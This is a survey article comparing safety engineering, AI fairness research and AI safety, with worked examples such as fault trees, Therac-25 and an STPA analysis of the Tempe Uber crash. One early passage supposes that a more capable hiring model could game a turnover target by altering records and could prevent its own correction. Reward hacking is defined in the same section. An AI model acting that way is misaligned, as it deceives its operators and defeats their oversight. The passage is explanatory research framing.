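# AI safety, safety engineering and AI fairness research: their origins, methods and disagreements

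## Three communities and the meanings of "safety"

Three research communities study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Safety engineering is the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems, such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices, and removing or controlling them. AI fairness research studies how to measure, explain and correct bias and discrimination in automated systems. AI safety, in the narrower of the term's two current senses, is the research community that formed from about 2000 to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. The communities disagree about methods, evidence, priorities and the meaning of "safety", a word engineers had used in a fairly settled sense for decades before people applied it to chatbots.

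The three communities look differently at the same system, such as a model that screens job applicants. Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 applications a month. The model scores each one, and a recruiter reads only the top 500.

A safety engineer would ask what could go wrong in operation. The software that reads the CVs might garble two-column layouts, so that the model scores nonsense. The supplier might update the model without telling the retailer. After months of sensible-looking lists, the recruiter might stop checking them. A fairness researcher would ask whom the system treats worse. If women reach the top 500 half as often as equally qualified men, the researcher would want to know whether the model learned this gap from the retailer's past hiring decisions, and what the rejected women can do about it.

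An AI safety researcher would ask what a far more capable successor to this model would pursue. If told to reduce staff turnover, it might favour applicants who have no other job prospects, or alter the records the retailer uses to calculate turnover. Someone would notice and correct this in a weak system, but the researcher worries about a system capable enough to prevent the correction.

### Basic terms

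Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, follows safety engineering in defining AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. In this tradition, *harm* is physical damage, to people's bodies first and then to property, with psychological health and the environment as later additions. A *hazard* is a state of a system that, together with unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. Habli's example is a car's vision system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading hurts nobody by itself, but it can kill if there is a queue of stationary traffic round the bend. An *accident* is a loss that nobody intended. Engineers treat harm caused deliberately and with malice as a security event.

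*Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its probability, usually by multiplying them. A fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten people has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. So does a fault with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100,000. By this calculation, a very unlikely event can deserve as much attention as a fairly likely one if it is harmful enough. Much of the disagreement between the communities is about whether the calculation still works when nobody can measure the probability. Habli is wary of it even in ordinary cases, because estimates depend on things that are hard to quantify, such as how people will actually use a tool. Whether a risk is *acceptable* is a further, social judgement, and Habli wants the people who would bear the risk to take part in it.

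A *general-purpose model* performs many different tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots do. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models are hard to fit into the engineer's scheme because hazard analysis starts from a stated purpose and setting, and Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid stating one. A company that uses the model for a specific task knows the purpose, but it seldom has enough access to the model and its training data to estimate how likely harm is. If the retailer's screening tool is mostly another company's language model, neither company has all the information a risk assessment needs.

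Fairness researchers use *bias* to mean a systematic skew in a system's errors or decisions that disadvantages some group. They also have their own terms for the resulting harms, and *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of them from the safety engineer's side. An *allocative* harm withholds an opportunity or resource from people in a marginalised group, as when the screening model passes over qualified women. A *representational* harm reinforces a group's subordinate standing, for instance through stereotypes. Neither has to involve an injury, so the traditional engineering definition of harm leaves both out.

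*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The retailer wanted a contented workforce and used the turnover figure as a proxy for it. Improving that figure in a way the system's designers did not intend is *reward hacking*. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

### AI ethics and the three lineages

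Fairness research is one part of a wider community, AI ethics, though people often use the two names interchangeably. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the language of AI ethics papers with that of AI safety papers. It places bias and fairness among the topics of AI ethics, along with the management of workers by algorithm, the unequal effects of AI on the environment, labour conditions, the transparency of institutions, and ways of giving affected people a part in design. Words for catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) occur only in the safety papers. Even if a screening model made errors at the same rate for every group, AI ethics researchers would still have plenty to study, because the model might offer rejected applicants no reasons and no appeal, or the retailer might start using it to score existing staff.

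The table compares the three lineages. Effective altruism, in the last column, is a movement that directs money and careers to where its members calculate they do the most good.

| Lineage | Founding decade | Typical system studied | Main venues | Typical funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | 1950s | Aircraft, reactors, railways, medical devices | SAFECOMP conference, the journal *Safety Science*, standards committees | Industry, government agencies, research councils, Lloyd's Register Foundation |
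| AI fairness research | 1960s for bias in tests; 2010s for bias in AI | Hiring, credit, policing, face analysis and health-care algorithms | Conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO | Universities, public research agencies, charitable foundations, some technology companies |
| AI safety | 2000s | Frontier models and their more capable successors | Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR; the AI Alignment Forum website | Philanthropists, many with ties to effective altruism; AI companies; more recently governments |

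The other two communities have no real counterpart to safety engineering's standards committees. Safety engineers have written much of what they agree on into documents such as IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and regulators often accept compliance as evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

### The narrow and wide senses of "AI safety"

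In its narrow sense, "AI safety" means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, while its wide sense covers work to prevent any harm from AI, including harm from a biased screening model. People disagree about which sense came first.

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, described the dispute over the term's meaning after chatbots had made it popular. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks to lend fairly, because different problems need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had long focused on existential risk, asked people to say which concern they meant. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that academic researchers,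 and later the trust and safety teams of technology companies, had used the term broadly from the start, and that the people trying to narrow it were the newcomers.

A founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute remembers the history differently in the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. In this account, people worried about extinction adopted the label around 2015, partly to make their cause respectable by associating it with problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that some of them later coined "AI existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning. Albergotti likewise writes that, for most of the preceding decade, the term belonged to a small group concerned with catastrophe. These histories don't settle what "AI safety" should mean now, but Nelson and the essayist may both be right, since Nelson is describing the work of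 making algorithmic systems safe and the essay is about who used the term.

Safety engineers can fairly regard both camps as latecomers to the term. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineering definition of safety, which covers harm to health, property and the environment, and track how far current usage has moved from it. They borrow the idea of concept creep from psychology, where Nick Haslam used it for the gradual widening of terms such as "bullying" and "trauma". In their account, "safety" has spread sideways to new kinds of problem, including both systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards to milder harms such as lowered emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether this change is good or bad. A broader meaning may push developers to specify which harms they have considered when they write a safety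 case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The term may also become too broad to guide anyone.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for the wide sense

The fullest defence of the wide sense is *What Is AI Safety?* by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025). They start with a simple account that they call the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many people in the field would agree with that if asked. But the concept people profess can differ from the one they apply when they decide which projects count, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two habits of speech and practice in AI safety that clash with the simple account.

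One approach is to reserve the term "safety" for catastrophes that future AI systems might cause. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, cites the danger that powerful misaligned AIs pose to civilisation as its reason for existing. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety first mentioned harm in general, then described the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. Under this Catastrophic Conception, research on bias, privacy or misinformation is marginal, even though it is about harm from AI.

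The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this has to mean the two share a method of identifying hazards, analysing how likely each one is and managing the risk. If they shared only a wish to prevent harm, this would be the Safety Conception again. Some AI research fits the method well, such as work on detecting abnormal inputs. But the Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license the training of large models, because neither uses an engineer's methods.

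They then ask which concept would be *best* to have, and set two tests. A good concept should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and using it should help reduce harm.

Their case is strong as an explanation of harmful outputs. Most technical AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models and is not specific to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text it learned from, and assigning those outputs to different fields hides this common cause.

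The practical half of the argument is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities that rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. One considers all projects, another only those about future catastrophe, and the third only those that use engineering methods. The unrestricted community does best, but that result is almost guaranteed by the assumption that it chooses on merit. Real funders and agencies with a very wide remit may choose by fashion or political pressure instead. Albergotti illustrates the institutional point with the US workplace safety agency, which would probably do its job worse if it also had to police discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

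Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that work on catastrophe would lose priority under a wide definition. They answer that it would keep its priority if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it does not, but offer no estimate. Their real disagreement with people like Yudkowsky is about whether it does, and redefining the field does not resolve that.

Later work gives some support to their description of how people use the term. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of ethics papers. Some of that gap comes from the method, because Silva gave the classifier a narrow definition of safety and allowed each paper only one category. A paper mainly about discrimination would therefore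 have been counted as ethics, whatever its authors called it. Silva also read the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, without relying on the classifier, and found that most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press by a co-author of a review of 383 safety papers, warns that the narrow sense also sidelines engineers who are already fixing today's brittle systems.

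### Whether fairness work is safety work

If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, much fairness research is already AI safety research. They conclude that the two kinds of work should appear at the same conferences, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should consider projects that are not presented as reducing catastrophic risk.

They do not cover all of AI ethics, however. Questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm. A person may be owed an explanation of a decision even when the explanation isn't meant to prevent another bad one. Accountability aims mainly at justice for people a system has already harmed. So a project to close the gap between men and women in the retailer's shortlists counts as safety work, but a project on whether an employer may let a machine reject applicants at all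 might not.

Fearnley and colleagues, a University of York group of safety researchers and scholars from fields such as philosophy, law and sociology, would define safety differently. They want to add psychological harm to the engineer's list but exclude systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. These harms build up slowly through politics, culture and the economy, and the engineer's techniques for identifying and estimating risk do not work on them. Under the group's proposal, "safe AI" covers physical and psychological harm, and "ethical AI" is the wider category that also includes social, political and economic harm.

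This objection is persuasive about the erosion of democracy but much less so about the screening model. A gap in shortlisting rates shows up in the retailer's own records within months, and the retailer can test a remedy by running it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, classed discriminatory hiring algorithms with self-driving car crashes, as accidental harms from systems that fail or behave unexpectedly. An engineer can't as easily assess how thousands of such tools together affect women's position in the labour market.

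Habli, also one of Fearnley's co-authors, cares less about the label. He thinks discrimination matters whether it is called a safety problem or an ethical one, and that engineers should include it in the assessment wherever it causally affects the system, partly because a safety measure can make an inequality worse. If the retailer responded to garbled CVs by rejecting every document in an unusual format, it would remove one of the engineer's hazards, but it might well turn away more applicants who trained abroad.

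## Safety engineering: preventing accidents by designing the whole system

Safety engineering initially focused on component failures. In 1949 the US military issued a procedure for *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which engineers list every component of a design, each way it could fail and how that failure would affect the rest of the design. In 1962 engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the *fault tree* while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. They started from the event they most wanted to prevent, an accidental launch, and reasoned backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems* that both methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which components fail or people make errors.

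### A worked fault tree

A fault tree puts the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, while an AND gate means all the causes must occur together. If the causes under an AND gate are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously ten times a year. An automatic shut-off should stop the inflow, and if it doesn't, a relief valve should vent the gas. The tank ruptures only if both barriers fail. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other, the chance that both fail is

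0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million demands. At ten demands a year, the tank would rupture about once in 100,000 years.

But the same technician may have set both devices wrongly, or the same cold spell may have frozen them. Engineers often allow for this with a *beta factor*, the share of each barrier's failures that have a common cause and so disable both. With a beta factor of 5%, the chance of a joint failure is

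(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

That is about 5 in 100,000 demands, roughly fifty times worse, and the expected interval between ruptures drops to roughly 2,000 years. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. In this model, a third barrier of the same kind would barely help, because whatever disabled the first two would disable it as well. Buying the relief valve from another manufacturer and having a different crew maintain it would help more. The 5% is largely a judgement, though the IEC 61508 standard includes a scoring scheme for estimating it.

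The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example of how wrong estimates of failure rates can be. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing battery smoke, but the malfunction shut down the unit that powered it.

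### Therac-25 and the trouble with software

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, such as valves and batteries, but software doesn't wear out, and when it is dangerous the cause is usually its design. The standard example is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Without the target in the way, the strong beam could kill the patient. On earlier models, hardware interlocks physically prevented this. The Therac-25 relied mostly on software instead, and the manufacturer's first safety analysis had left the software out, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page. In Tyler, Texas, a software flaw appeared only when an experienced operator corrected the treatment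 mode within a few seconds of typing it. Part of the software missed the correction, and the machine fired with settings that didn't match.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found the same error in the software of an older machine, the Therac-20, whose hardware interlocks had limited the consequences. Code with a long and apparently safe record became lethal when the manufacturer reused it in the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks. Correcting individual faults did not prevent further accidents. The manufacturer had modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985 after an overdose elsewhere. That December, a patient there developed red parallel stripes on her hip, and nobody acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents explained them. In January 1987, the Yakima machine overdosed another patient because of a different software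 flaw.

No authority officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson had only partial information in *Medical Devices* about how the company developed and checked its software, but the comparison with the Therac-20 doesn't depend on the missing records. In 2017, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still fit hardware backups, software often controls those too.

### Normal accidents and safety cases

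The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued that some accidents can't be blamed on any one faulty part. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In a system with *complex interactions*, small failures combine in ways that operators can neither foresee nor see as they happen. In a system with *tight coupling*, each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff, and that extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

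Other researchers were less pessimistic. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites work on "high-reliability organisations", which can keep good safety records with imperfect equipment because staff cross-check one another and treat small irregularities as warnings. The dispute is hard to settle from the record, because decades without a disaster could reflect either a well-run plant or an accident-prone design that hasn't failed yet.

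The 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people and changed how British regulators judged safety. On 6 July, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a plate that wasn't leak-tight. When the other pump stopped that night, the new shift started the one under maintenance, unaware that its valve was missing. Gas leaked out and exploded. The platform's walls could hold back fire but not a blast, its fire pumps were on manual control to protect divers, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the flames.

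Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. In a safety case, the operator had to show that it had identified and controlled the major hazards of its own installation. Previously, it could largely satisfy the regulator by following detailed rules about equipment. Operators of British nuclear plants and large chemical sites were already writing similar documents before the inquiry.

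The quality of a safety case depends on having people willing to challenge it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed an aircraft with a long flying history must be safe, and had missed the fire hazard. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that official critics achieve little unless they have independence, information and some power over the decision.

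### STAMP: safety as a control problem

In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, proposed a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem: accidents happen when a system's controllers, which may be people, computers or organisations, don't keep it within certain limits. A controller issues commands and receives feedback. It also keeps a *process model*, its picture of the state of whatever it controls, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong.

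*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the loop with a spacecraft whose computer cut its engines in mid-air, the most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The software was supposed to shut down the engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. But the legs shook as they unfolded, the sensors registered the shaking as a touchdown, and the software stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

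The sensors were sensitive, as the engineers wanted, and the software worked as specified. Making either more reliable would not have saved the lander, because the requirements didn't cover false signals. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, so a reliable component can still be unsafe when the specification is wrong for the situation. An unreliable component can also be safe. For example, a lift that fails to leave the ground floor every other morning is unreliable, but the failure doesn't put anyone at risk of falling.

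Leveson and Thomas therefore call safety an *emergent* property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. The weight of an aircraft is the sum of the weights of its parts. Treating safety the same way assumes that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, that failures are independent and that there are no feedback loops. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical systems, but argue that they are not for systems full of software.

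STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the model to find hazards in a design. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many they missed, at lower cost. But Leveson and Thomas invented the method, and their evidence for this claim is mainly presentations at workshops run by their own university. STPA also doesn't estimate how probable each scenario is, so an engineer who can afford only some of the fixes needs another way to rank them.

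### The Tempe crash in four steps

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its findings are enough to work through the four steps of STPA, although the investigators didn't use the method.

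The analyst starts by naming the losses to prevent. Rismani and colleagues define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, so it need not be physical, and STPA could cover an unfair hiring decision. In the car example, the loss is a death, and the hazard is a car heading towards a person with too little room to stop or steer clear.

The analyst also draws a boundary round whatever the organisation can influence. For Uber, this included the car, the software, the operator and the company's managers. Uber couldn't make pedestrians use crosswalks, so a sound analysis has to assume that some won't. Herzberg was crossing away from one, and the NTSB thought the methamphetamine in her blood might have impaired her judgement. The safety constraint is still that the car must be able to avoid anyone in the road, wherever and however they cross.

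**Control structure.** Analysts next draw a diagram of who controls what, with the highest authority at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. In Tempe, Arizona's transport department had authority over Uber's testing, Uber's managers directed the operator, the operator could override the driving system, and the driving system controlled the brakes and steering.

Gaps in the feedback are visible even without analyzing a crash. Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission to test, so the department had little information about the risks. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The driving system didn't alert the operator when it detected an emergency and began withholding braking.

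**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how each command in the diagram could create a hazard. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways, and the Tempe crash includes an example of each.

| How a command can be unsafe | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|
| It is missing when safety requires it | The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not slow down for her |
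| It creates a hazard | Uber's setup switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever the driving system was in control |
| It comes too early or too late | The operator began to steer away 0.02 seconds before impact |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The driving system held back emergency braking for a full second after recognising that a collision was imminent |

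In the last step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action could occur. The software did not brake earlier because its process model was wrong. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it predicted that she would stay still. When it classified her consistently for a moment as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would continue along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

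Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash within its permitted braking limit, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

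Volvo's braking system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the car's brake module couldn't resolve conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo fixed both problems after the crash. Volvo also ran 20 simulated versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

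The operator had been streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cited research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, even though it checked infrequently. The division running the tests had no safety department or formal safety plan.

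Each scenario yields a requirement, and Uber later made many of the changes an analyst would have asked for: software that keeps an object's history and accounts for jaywalking, no delay before emergency braking, a second crew member, and a camera system that warns operators when they look away.

Such an analysis is easier to complete after an accident, but Uber could have identified jaywalkers as a hazard beforehand. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Yet the software they supervised had no means of predicting this hazard. An STPA could have revealed that mismatch before the crash, although Uber's managers might not have acted on it.

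The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. These findings are compatible with STPA, which treats the operator as one of several controllers. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash still has to ask why the design depended on one person staying alert through hours when usually nothing happened.

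### The engineers' case about AI

Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A better object classifier might well have saved Herzberg. Safety engineers accept the value of better components, but they object to treating a test of a component as proof that its use is safe. Testing the classifier on labelled images could not have revealed that Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, or that nobody was checking whether operators watched the road.

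Kroll and colleagues extend this to AI generally. They regard good results on benchmarks for bias, robustness or alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a safe system, because the model is only one component. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that a patient mustn't take, the outcome depends partly on whether the nurse who checks its advice has the time and information to catch the mistake, so the same model may be acceptable on one ward and dangerous on another. Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons from organisations that had disasters, but rushed schedules and suppressed bad news may be just as common in companies where nothing went wrong. That makes it hard to say how much each factor raises the risk, though it doesn't affect the logical point that a system can fail while every part meets its specification.

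The most direct application of Leveson's work to AI is *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which considers what seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World* would mean for AI. Drawing on the lesson that reliability is not safety, Dobbe criticises technical AI safety research for concentrating on the model and its objective. In his example, developers might adjust a crime-prediction model's outputs until they pass a fairness test, but officers can still use the model to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Those arrests then become training data for the next model.

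Dobbe also applies Leveson's doubts about probability to machine learning. Training usually rewards a model for being right more often, which combines many different dangers into one number without guaranteeing safety against any of them. He wants designers to write explicit constraints and build safeguards outside the model for when it fails. To identify those safeguards, he sets four conditions for any controller: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the system, feedback about the system's state, and a model of how the system behaves.

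He tests these on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-classification system. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the system could trigger action against families, but it used illegitimate inputs, did not represent how a false accusation affects a household, and had no safeguard to prevent one. He thinks a proper process model would have exposed these hazards "naturally". This is optimistic, because someone would first have had to regard a family's ruin as a loss worth preventing. Still, his analysis shows that an engineer's questions can apply to a harm that involves no physical machinery.

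Dobbe argues that operators' errors result from their working environment. He warns that laws requiring "human oversight" of AI can leave front-line staff to rubber-stamp decisions and take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Standards for AI in vehicles and machinery

Standards committees have begun writing some of this into rules for AI. The main functional-safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Uber's driving system reported none on the night of the crash. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation.

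ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both for vehicles that use AI. Manufacturers who follow it must derive the safety requirements for an AI component from hazards to the vehicle as a whole. They must specify the conditions the component has to handle and manage training and test data as carefully as any other safety-related part, with its own requirements and checks. They must then argue, with evidence, that the component is safe enough, and keep monitoring it once the vehicles are on the road. For a system like Uber's, this would mean stating that the software has to predict the movements of people crossing the road anywhere, then checking that the data included people pushing bicycles at night. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it.

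For machinery and other industrial equipment, the starting point is ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, a technical report that offers guidance but imposes no requirements. It sorts AI by how it is used, from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety, and by whether existing functional-safety methods can show that the technology is dependable. For some AI technology, no known set of methods can show this. One remedy in the report is to back up the AI with conventional safety equipment. For instance, a learned program might plan a robot arm's movements, while a light curtain and a hard-wired switch cut the power whenever someone steps too close. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn the guidance into requirements.

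The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. Manufacturers can't certify these components themselves.

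## AI fairness research: measuring and contesting unequal harm

The central problem of AI fairness research arose earlier, with written tests. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money. These employers and universities relied on tests in which Black candidates scored lower on average, so psychologists had to work out when a gap in scores amounted to discrimination. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their answers, which by 1976 included several of the definitions that computer scientists would publish as new after 2011.

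### Fairness in tests, 1966 to 1976

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first quantitative definition of test bias. Suppose a college fits a single line to predict students' grades from their entrance test scores. Cleary called the test biased if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for some group, and it looks unfair to that group if the predictions are too low. She checked the SAT at three state-supported colleges and found little bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted somewhat higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

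Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still exclude too many capable people. He thought that if 50% of one group of applicants and 30% of another would do a job well, the employer should select from the two groups at rates in the ratio 5 to 3. An imprecise test with a single cutoff will usually select a smaller share of the lower-scoring group than that, because many people who would have done the job well score just below the cutoff.

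That same year Richard Darlington expressed these ideas in terms of correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together. In the table, the correlation with success is 0.2 for group membership (the value Darlington used in his own graph) and 0.5 for test scores. The equivalences in the last column are exact only when the variables follow a bell-shaped joint distribution.

| Definition of a fair test | Correlation allowed between group and score | In the example | Relative in machine learning |
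|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | Group–success divided by score–success | 0.4 | *Sufficiency*: a given score implies the same chance of success in every group |
| Thorndike's | The same as group–success | 0.2 | None |
| Darlington's third | Group–success times score–success | 0.1 | *Separation*: equally successful people have the same chance of any given score, whatever their group |
| No link between group and score | None | 0 | *Demographic parity*: every group has the same selection rate |

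A test that satisfies the definition in one row fails the other three. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly, or if success is unrelated to group. Oddly, Cleary's definition permits a stronger correlation between group and score when the test is worse. If the test's correlation with success were only 0.25, the permitted correlation between group and score would rise to 0.8.

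Work on such definitions almost stopped after 1976. Nancy Cole had proposed in 1973 that selectors should accept capable people at the same rate in every group. In 2001 she wrote that three decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness. Robert Linn had already pointed out that each definition contained a value judgement that statistics couldn't settle. Governments made some of these judgements. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a policy it had adopted without public debate. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

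Test makers did keep one narrower tool, *differential item functioning*. They compare how people of equal ability from different groups answer a single question, and review or drop the question if the results differ. Since they usually measure ability by the total score on the same test, the method can't detect a bias that affects every question equally.

### From biased software to a research field

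Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum extended the discussion to software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which sorts biases by origin. *Preexisting* bias comes from society, as when the retailer's screening model learns from managers who preferred men. *Technical* bias comes from the machine's constraints. Airline booking systems, for instance, listed flights over several screens, and travel agents seldom looked past the first. *Emergent* bias appears when the users or their circumstances change. The program that assigned new American doctors to hospitals was designed when few women studied medicine, and it served couples badly once many doctors were married to each other.

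*Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that deleting race and sex from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination when other information can stand in for them. If nearly everyone in a postcode is Black, a rule that refuses loans to that postcode has much the same effect as a rule that mentions race. Refusing loans by neighbourhood in this way is known as redlining.

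*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defined fairness for individuals, requiring a system to treat similar people similarly. Someone must first define a distance between any two applicants for the task, from 0 for interchangeable to 1 for completely different. The system may decide partly by chance, but the probabilities it gives two applicants can differ by no more than the distance between them. If two of the retailer's applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of being shortlisted, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

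Dwork and colleagues rejected equal selection rates as a sufficient test of fairness because a hostile employer could shortlist the best men and an equal share of women chosen for being weak, then cite the women's poor interviews as grounds for hiring none of them. Their own rule, that similar people should be treated similarly, prevents this. But it depends on a measure of how similar two people are, and they admit that justifying one is among the hardest parts of the scheme. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might set and publish this measure. Whoever sets it would have to decide, for example, how much a gap in a woman's CV after having children should separate her from another applicant, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about that too.

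In December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop at NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* presents it as a response to a White House report on big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it. The workshop grew into a conference, now called FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018. ACM FAccT expected more than 450 people, including lawyers and social scientists, and its funders included Google and Facebook's research arm.

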